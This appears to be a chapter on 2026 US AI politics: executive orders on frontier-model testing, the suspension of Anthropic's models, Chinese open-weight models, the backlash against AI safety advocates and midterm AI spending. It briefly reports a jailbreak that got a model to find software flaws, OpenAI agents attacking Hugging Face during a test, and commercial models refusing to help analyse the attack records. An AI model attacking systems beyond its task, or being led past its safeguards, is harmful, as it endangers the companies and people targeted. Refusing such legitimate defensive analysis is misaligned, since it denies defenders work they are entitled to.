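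A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). The label does not fit the people involved. OpenAI supported the order, several rival companies had planned to send executives to the signing, and the bankers who worried about Mythos feared hacked accounts rather than extinction. Musk, who helped stop the order, had supported the stricter SB 1047 two years earlier.

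Trump's explanation was that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The 90-day period was the most concrete problem. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks and industry leaders considered three months an eternity in AI. The actual delay under the draft would have depended on how soon a developer would otherwise have released its model. A company that already spends two months testing a finished model would have lost about one month, while a company ready to release at once would have lost all three.

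### The order of June 2026

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The revised order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials who had to be consulted.

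The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
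3. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they share it with other partners.
4. Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, for example to protect banks and power stations.

Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this clause rules out an FDA for AI, but that the rest of the section sets up much of what such an agency would need.

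The clause also protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. A later provision preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, including export controls.

Deregulationists cautiously welcomed the order. In an interview for *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it "a step in the right direction" because it was voluntary. But he thought giving the NSA's director so much discretion was dangerous, and warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

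Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes the order as a defeat for accelerationists. It argues that opponents of regulation had assumed models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that Mythos proved them wrong. It says capable models turn even committed opponents into "begrudging regulators". Cruz, who had tried to stop the states from regulating AI, was now urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk". The argument is persuasive about cybersecurity, where officials could see what Mythos did, but less persuasive about regulation in general, because Trump had agreed only to a voluntary scheme for one kind of danger and had not settled what would happen if a model failed the test.

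### Approval without published rules

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from accessing either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone.

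Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws it found. Anthropic had seen the jailbreak uncover only a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that nobody could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but outsiders had little other evidence because the government gave the company no detailed reasons in writing.

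In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 government-approved companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after further government testing.

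Many people on different sides of the debate complained that years of opposition to formal rules had led to something worse. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz regrets that nobody had used those years to lay the groundwork for predictable procedures. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that the voluntary order had become a licensing regime in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. Techdirt calls the result a "much dumber and much worse version" of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of doing.

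An example illustrates the investors' complaint about unpredictability. If officials took 30 days to review every model, each developer would lose a month of sales but could plan for it. If they instead cleared nine models out of ten immediately and held the tenth for a year, for unpublished reasons, the average loss would rise only slightly, to 1.2 months, but a developer could not know whether it would lose nothing or a whole year. "The AI party now has a hall monitor who is also diluting the punch," said the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He expected investors to value AI companies less because of this unpredictability.

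The White House denied that it was licensing anything. As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 publicly, an official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when to release their models. This may be legally correct about GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that resisted. It cannot be correct about Fable 5, because Anthropic was obeying a binding directive.

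Deregulationists have a better reply. The Commerce Department used existing powers that no state law, including SB 1047, would have taken away. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and its formal rules did not restrain federal officials. On this view, people who dislike arbitrary power should limit export controls instead of adding a new agency. Thierer's protest against the takedown is consistent with this.

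The reply shows that some formal rules would not have helped Anthropic, but a federal law with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal could have, because Anthropic could have invoked it in court. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Ball proposed a lighter version, summarised by SmarterX, in which the government would certify independent auditors. They would check each company against its own published safety framework instead of approving models one at a time.

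Others blamed Anthropic. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, wrote that a company which calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. Verdon similarly claims that warnings bring about what they warn of. Anthropic's publicity probably made officials more nervous. But Mythos could find security flaws regardless of how Anthropic described it, and keeping quiet about this would have left banks and hospitals unprepared.

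According to Techdirt, the White House has not disclosed the testing criteria for the framework that followed the June order or which models it covers, though it will reportedly exclude open models. Small start-ups therefore do not know the rules, while Anthropic has agreed to give the government early access to its models and to assign staff to the government's concerns, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Andreessen had warned that regulation would favour large companies with friends in Washington. An informal system may favour them even more, because connections to officials matter most when the rules are unwritten.

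### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government had been in conflict with Anthropic since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI it bought "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. In February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using the models in their government work.

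A deregulationist would separate the Pentagon's own buying decision from its decision to restrict other companies. The Pentagon, like any customer, can buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms. But when it tells other companies whom they may buy from, it uses state power to punish a seller for the contract it offered. A free-market economist would object to that even if she thought Anthropic's terms were foolish. Some accelerationists might side with the Pentagon because the designation pushes military AI towards developers with fewer scruples. Verdon could not comfortably join them, because he fears a government that controls the most capable AI.

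Sacks had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". That charge is strange given the events of 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Commerce Department forced the company's best product, Fable 5, off the market for more than two weeks. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department's action looked like payback for the earlier refusal, but nobody has shown that it was. The White House also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and this is some evidence that it was really worried about security.

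The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company that keeps control of its product.

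### Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price. American AI shares lost about $470 billion within three days.

Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026) (roughly, "After $470 billion evaporates, America reveals its real motive for blocking Chinese AI") is an interview with Zheng Ge, a Chinese legal scholar who strongly opposes a ban on Chinese open models. He describes a White House official accusing Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the answers of someone else's model, and a Treasury secretary threatening sanctions. According to the interview, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the White House that a ban would kill American companies. Two days later, 25 larger firms,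 including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta but not Anthropic, signed a letter supporting open-weight models.

Ball, who had moved to OpenAI, argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that accelerationists cheered for them. Leading companies use profits from their current models to pay for the next ones. Free competitors push prices down, so the leaders have less to invest and the next model comes later. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion a year from its models, spending half on building better ones and half on other costs. If cheap competition halves its revenue and its other costs stay the same, it has nothing left for the next model.

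The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that open models slow the arrival of the best model but speed up the spread of good ones. A hospital that paid $10 million a year for AI might get something nearly as good for $1 million, and ten times as many hospitals could then afford it. Lambert and Ball can both be right, because the two processes are separate. An accelerationist who cares most about getting the best model sooner has a reason to want OpenAI's profits protected, while Verdon, who wants everyone to have AI, has a reason to welcome Kimi K3.

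A deregulationist would ask whether Chinese models do enough harm to justify telling American companies what software they may use, and she does not have to choose between these kinds of speed. Zheng reports that Ball wanted the government to create a great deal of regulatory risk around Chinese models to keep American firms away from them. If so, he was recommending for foreign competitors the kind of uncertainty he had condemned a month earlier when it affected American ones. He could answer that the Constitution protects American developers and not Moonshot, but the start-ups that would suffer from the uncertainty are American too.

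Zheng thinks the security argument is mostly a cover for high prices. He cites an incident from that summer in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test. Several commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the records as dangerous, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. The case shows that open models can help defenders, but not that the security worry is insincere, since nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to help criminals.

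Lambert estimated that China was only three to five months behind. Delaying every release by the May draft's full 90 days would have used up between three-fifths and all of that lead, while a 30-day delay uses up between a fifth and a third, so Sacks's objection to the draft had some substance. But the estimate also means that a bank has only a few months to fix its software before anyone can download a model like Mythos, and an American scheme that excludes open models does not lengthen that time.

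The dispute continued into November, when The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had called the spread of Chinese models in American companies a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and helping American open models to compete. Their party had promised to leave the industry alone, but these measures would add a restriction and a subsidy to its policy.

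### The position in late 2026

By September accelerationists had regained much of their influence. Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March but was helping to lead the president's science council, whose members included Andreessen and Zuckerberg. Basu describes Trump's policy as an "accelerationist AI doctrine". Yet the government did not return to leaving AI alone. On 4 October, about three weeks after calling fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", Trump announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Giving the job to an intelligence official suggests that Trump sees advanced AI largely as a matter of national security, the area where deregulationists have the least success in limiting the state.

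Trump's statements that autumn were mixed. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if guardrails mean private arrangements between officials and companies, but hard to reconcile if they mean rules that a company could read in advance and enforce against the government.

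States were adopting such rules instead. California's SB 53 was already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. As The Paypers explained in November, these companies will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up, so the usual complaint about regulatory capture is a weak objection to this law.

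Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. Trump's December order was meant to discourage such laws, but the White House has not opposed them consistently. In May, Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing for state-level rules with the White House's approval. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, which leaves Congress about a year to replace them with the single federal standard the administration wants.

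## The campaign against AI safety advocates in 2026

Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, six days after a researcher's resignation brought those fears to far more people than any earlier warning had. By then, his officials and his allies in the technology industry were accusing AI safety advocates of running an organised campaign funded by rich donors. They also said that Anthropic wanted rules to hold back its rivals and that the alarm was a Democratic cause. They directed much of their anger at effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. The effective altruism movement grew in the 2010s around causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and some members later made AI safety a priority to protect future generations (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

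### Two weeks in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He complained that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete but, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out, he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they believed a rival would go faster if they stopped.

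Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Companies rarely let a senior employee say such a thing about their main product. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

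The counter-attack began that week. Sacks co-hosts "All-In", a podcast run by technology investors. According to Basu, the hosts used much of their next episode to portray the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay that proposed slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

Technology shares fell when markets opened on Monday 14 September, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, lost 3.4 per cent. That day Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and took the call on stage, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Trump told the audience that the push to slow AI down suited "political people" and perhaps China, and that "the whole thing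 is a hoax". Huang agreed that Trump had seen through the issue, but also praised Coxon's courage and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously.

Trump continued on his own social network, comparing fears of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, a headline taken from one of the posts, Basu (2026) judged that Trump had made the debate starkly personal. Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

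An account linked to the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that on 16 September Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The same day, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the caption, which promised that America "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". By then the government was trying to cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

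The department had its own dispute with Anthropic, which was still fighting in court against its designation as a supply-chain risk. But the label "effective altruist" only partly fits the company. Scribner notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, but that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

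### Did anyone organise the alarm?

In November 2025, Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the work of researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) tries to prove that such coordination took place in 2026. The article, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's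 leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds through another group.

These links show that people close to effective altruism helped AI workers speak together. They did so fairly openly, since Wang quotes an acknowledgement of the two nonprofits' "organizational support". Other links in the article are weaker. Wang points out that Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. But Hedley took that job in 2024, two years after FTX collapsed. Wang also counts Adler's work for the Roots of Progress Institute as a link, although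 that organisation exists to promote technological progress.

Wang calls the letter a demand that the government slow AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a request for tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The difference matters because someone can want the means to slow AI development without wanting it slowed. Wang also notes that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI "kill switch" bill two days after the break-in became public, and that Anthropic is his campaign's second-largest source of money. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such totals come from employees and the political committees that employees fund. Lieu also had an obvious reason to act that week, because AI agents had attacked another company.

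The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, makes a more careful accusation about Coxon himself. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt and notes that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest. But he thinks Coxon was a committed doomer before he joined either company, and chose his moment with help from a network that knows how to use the media. If he is right, newspapers were wrong to portray Coxon as an ordinary programmer who had suddenly taken fright, but Coxon could still be right about the companies. Anti-smoking campaigners also had donors, press officers and long-held convictions, and they were right that cigarettes cause cancer.

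Organisation also does little to explain the size of the reaction. Coxon's post had 173 million views by late September. Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Effective altruists were already funding AI safety both times. If they could produce a reaction as large as the one to Coxon's post at will, they would probably have done so earlier.

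Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. One is that Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry. Surveys showed opinion on data centres shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. The other is what economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can begin almost by accident, for example when an algorithm promotes one post. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 173 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right either.

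Some safety advocates have made the same accusation against their critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", a term Andreessen had used for the whole movement in 2023. Another targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine became much more common after Coxon's post. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen's firm, the "All-In" podcast, or political groups such as Leading the Future, which the firm's founders fund.

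Johnston, who founded a group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His data have the same weakness as Wang's, which is that people who dislike a big story post about it at the same time whether or not anyone tells them to. He found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so the data cannot show how common such posts were on Twitter as a whole. He also found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss fears of AI as advertising. One of his nine lines, that existing liability law can take the place of regulation, is an ordinary deregulationist argument that Thierer has made for years.

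Both sides therefore have money, professional staff and allies who repeat their messages. Johnston admits this about his own side and says that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The donors are also hard to assign to one side. Effective altruists now want to slow the AI race, but they helped to fund it when Coefficient Giving, under its old name, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

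### Do safety-minded companies want to block their rivals?

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of its founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his further charge that the company was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor who co-founded LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side. Amodei rejected the charge and stressed what he had in common with Vice President Vance.

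Amodei's best answer was that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. That is true of a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Claude, but not of one that hopes to train a better model than Claude, which is the sort of company a dominant firm would want to keep out.

Trump's question about why a company would ask for regulation has at least two good answers. A company might want rules that cost it less than they cost its competitors. Or it might fear where the race is leading but be unable to slow down alone, as Coxon said of the researchers he had worked with. With either motive, a company would lobby for rules that bind its rivals, so the lobbying alone doesn't reveal which motive it has.

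The design of the rules is better evidence. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a law forbids anyone to build a more powerful model than the leader's present one, the rival catches up in six months and the leader loses its advantage. But a law that requires an expensive licence, and grants it automatically to companies that already have a powerful model, protects the leader from everyone behind it. California's and New York's transparency laws resemble neither example. Amodei's proposal for a slowdown could have either effect, depending on who had to slow down and when.

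Anthropic has interests at stake, and so do some of its allies. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI rules, and was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Mathur notes that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a major donor to AI safety groups, could make billions of dollars from the share sale. Tallinn told people at the United Nations in September that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was going, and he says he invested out of fear rather than for profit. Sceptics may doubt him, but a wish to raise the share price would not easily explain why Anthropic's own head of alignment science announced that the company had no plan.

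The companies on the other side had as much to lose. Nvidia's shares fell as soon as investors thought AI companies might buy fewer chips, and its chief executive was holding the telephone when Trump called the danger a hoax. Andreessen's firm and Sacks also had AI investments. OpenAI was on both sides, because Altman endorsed Amodei's essay while Greg Brockman, the company's president, was among the largest donors to the campaign against AI rules.

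### Does the concern belong to one party?

Trump also described the reaction against AI as a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, responds with polling from that week, in which 47 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres. That is slightly less than half, so the party was divided rather than hostile, but the opposition was clearly not confined to Democrats.

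Questions about data centres are a poor guide to what people think about extinction or the pace of research, because people can object to a data centre's noise and power use without having an opinion about superintelligence. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64 per cent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about their electricity bills.

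Surveys that ask about AI itself suggest that the worry is widespread. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast. Concern differed little between the parties in 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. However, Pew asked a year before Coxon's post, and concern is vaguer than a wish to slow research down.

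Politicians were divided in much the same way. Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, both took Coxon's warning seriously. On the day Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill, the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a revised bill on advanced AI. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them.

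Trump's allies reply that effective altruists recruit conservatives to make their cause look bipartisan. Their main example is Humans First, a campaign aimed at the president's own supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in its origins, and that some Trump allies suspect it is "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement that hides its backers. The suspicion may be partly right about how the group began. But more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Bannon has attacked Silicon Valley for years, and a donation alone would not explain why he wanted something stricter than California's law.

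The accusation could still become self-fulfilling, like one of Land's hyperstitions. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophe will become a sign of opposition to Trump. A Republican senator who worries about AI would then have to choose between saying so and keeping the president's support.

### The money in the midterm elections

The November 2026 general election was the first in which groups devoted to AI spent heavily. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. These committees had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to figures Gage takes from Transformer's tracker of official filings. The accelerationist and deregulationist side spent $27.9 million, while groups that wanted more rules spent $44.4 million, about 60 per cent more.

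These totals are provisional because committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports. They may also be too low. In South Carolina's Senate race, official records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

| Network | Main sources of money | What it wanted | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law in place of state laws | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
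| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the linked nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced developers, with support in both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

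Leading the Future's three losing candidates were Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, who also lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First supported, so the claim that Leading the Future lost every competitive race is true only if that race is left out.

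The record of the two groups that attacked the AI industry needs a similar correction. Gage reports eleven successes out of eleven, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. The groups had ten different targets, nine of them Republicans.

Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, which makes it very hard to tell what any of the money achieved. A Republican who would win a district by one point in an ordinary year might lose it by four because of a national swing. If advertising from Leading the Future wins back one point, she still loses by three, and the money looks wasted even though it helped her. A group that advertised against her can claim a victory that it would have had without spending anything.

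Researchers could learn more by comparing districts that received money with similar ones that did not. Even then, because the groups choose their races, a group that picks likely winners will appear more persuasive than it is. Public First's results offer a crude comparison, because it supported candidates in both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills. Its Republicans lost in Texas, Alabama and Florida, though Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska. A candidate's party predicted these results much better than the source of the advertising did.

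National swings affect votes on local questions less, because these carry no party label. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 such votes in ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places are not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already object. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters nationally said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the result does not distinguish voters who were thinking about Coxon from those who were thinking about their electricity bills.

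### Leicht's criticism

Anton Leicht, who had earlier wondered why the Tech Right chose such pro-technology enemies, thinks the campaign was a mistake even judged by its own goals. In *Failing the Future*, written in the spring of 2026, he argues that people who want fast AI progress hurt their cause by opposing every rule.

His first reason is that he expects Congress to regulate AI eventually, whatever anyone does, and people who have spent years denying the need for rules will have no proposals ready. Second, he expects careless companies to cause visible harm before then that modest rules could have prevented, and the public to blame the whole industry. Third, he expects populists of the left and right to attack AI in the 2028 presidential primaries, when moderates who took the industry's side will be unable to point to any record of dealing with AI's dangers.

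Leicht also explains why Leading the Future's tactics were unlikely to work. The group hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee whose spending against a few hostile candidates had frightened the rest of Congress. But Fairshake had no rich opponents, whereas an attack on a supporter of AI safety attracts money from the other side. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in New York, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was far from the front of a crowded field, and Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that becoming the enemy of a $100 million campaign gave him a useful boost. Leicht warned that Bores might still lose, but argued that a threat frightens politicians only if it indisputably works.

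He wants moderate accelerationists, through new organisations if necessary, to support a federal law in 2027 that includes outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers. They would then spend their money on politicians who could defend that law, instead of on defeating those who ask for more. He sees a hint of this approach in OpenAI's proposals for helping society adapt to rapid AI progress, though he suspects they may be mainly for show.

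Leicht is least convincing where he treats comprehensive regulation as inevitable. Congress debated a general internet privacy law for more than twenty years without passing one, and companies that stalled did very well in the meantime. The value of delay also depends on what a person is waiting for. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 might accept terrible laws in 2030 in exchange for three years free of regulation. A deregulationist who expects businesses to operate under the new laws for decades has much more reason to take Leicht's advice.

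The elections supported his doubts about the spending but could not confirm them because of the Democratic wave. Leading the Future did not change course. It finished with more than $20 million unspent and told reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares". One poor year is weak evidence about a plan that covers several elections, but the reply does not address Leicht's warning that 2028 will be harder for the industry. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance said it would also keep going and try to make AI money "politically toxic".

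### What Leading the Future told voters

Leading the Future is connected to e/acc through one of its donors, Andreessen, who had named Beff Jezos as one of his patron saints. But its public case was about jobs, competition with China and the cost of obeying different laws in different states. It did not tell voters that intelligence ought to spread through the universe, or that slowing it down was wrong in itself.

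The campaign's public arguments are weak evidence of what its donors believe, because consultants choose messages they expect voters to like. They are better evidence of what holds the alliance together. A politician who accepted Leading the Future's help had to promise something that a deregulationist or an ordinary nationalist could promise, and did not need to have heard of e/acc. If China agreed to the same limits on AI as America, and a single federal law replaced the state laws, most of these arguments would lose their force, but an accelerationist would still object to the limits.
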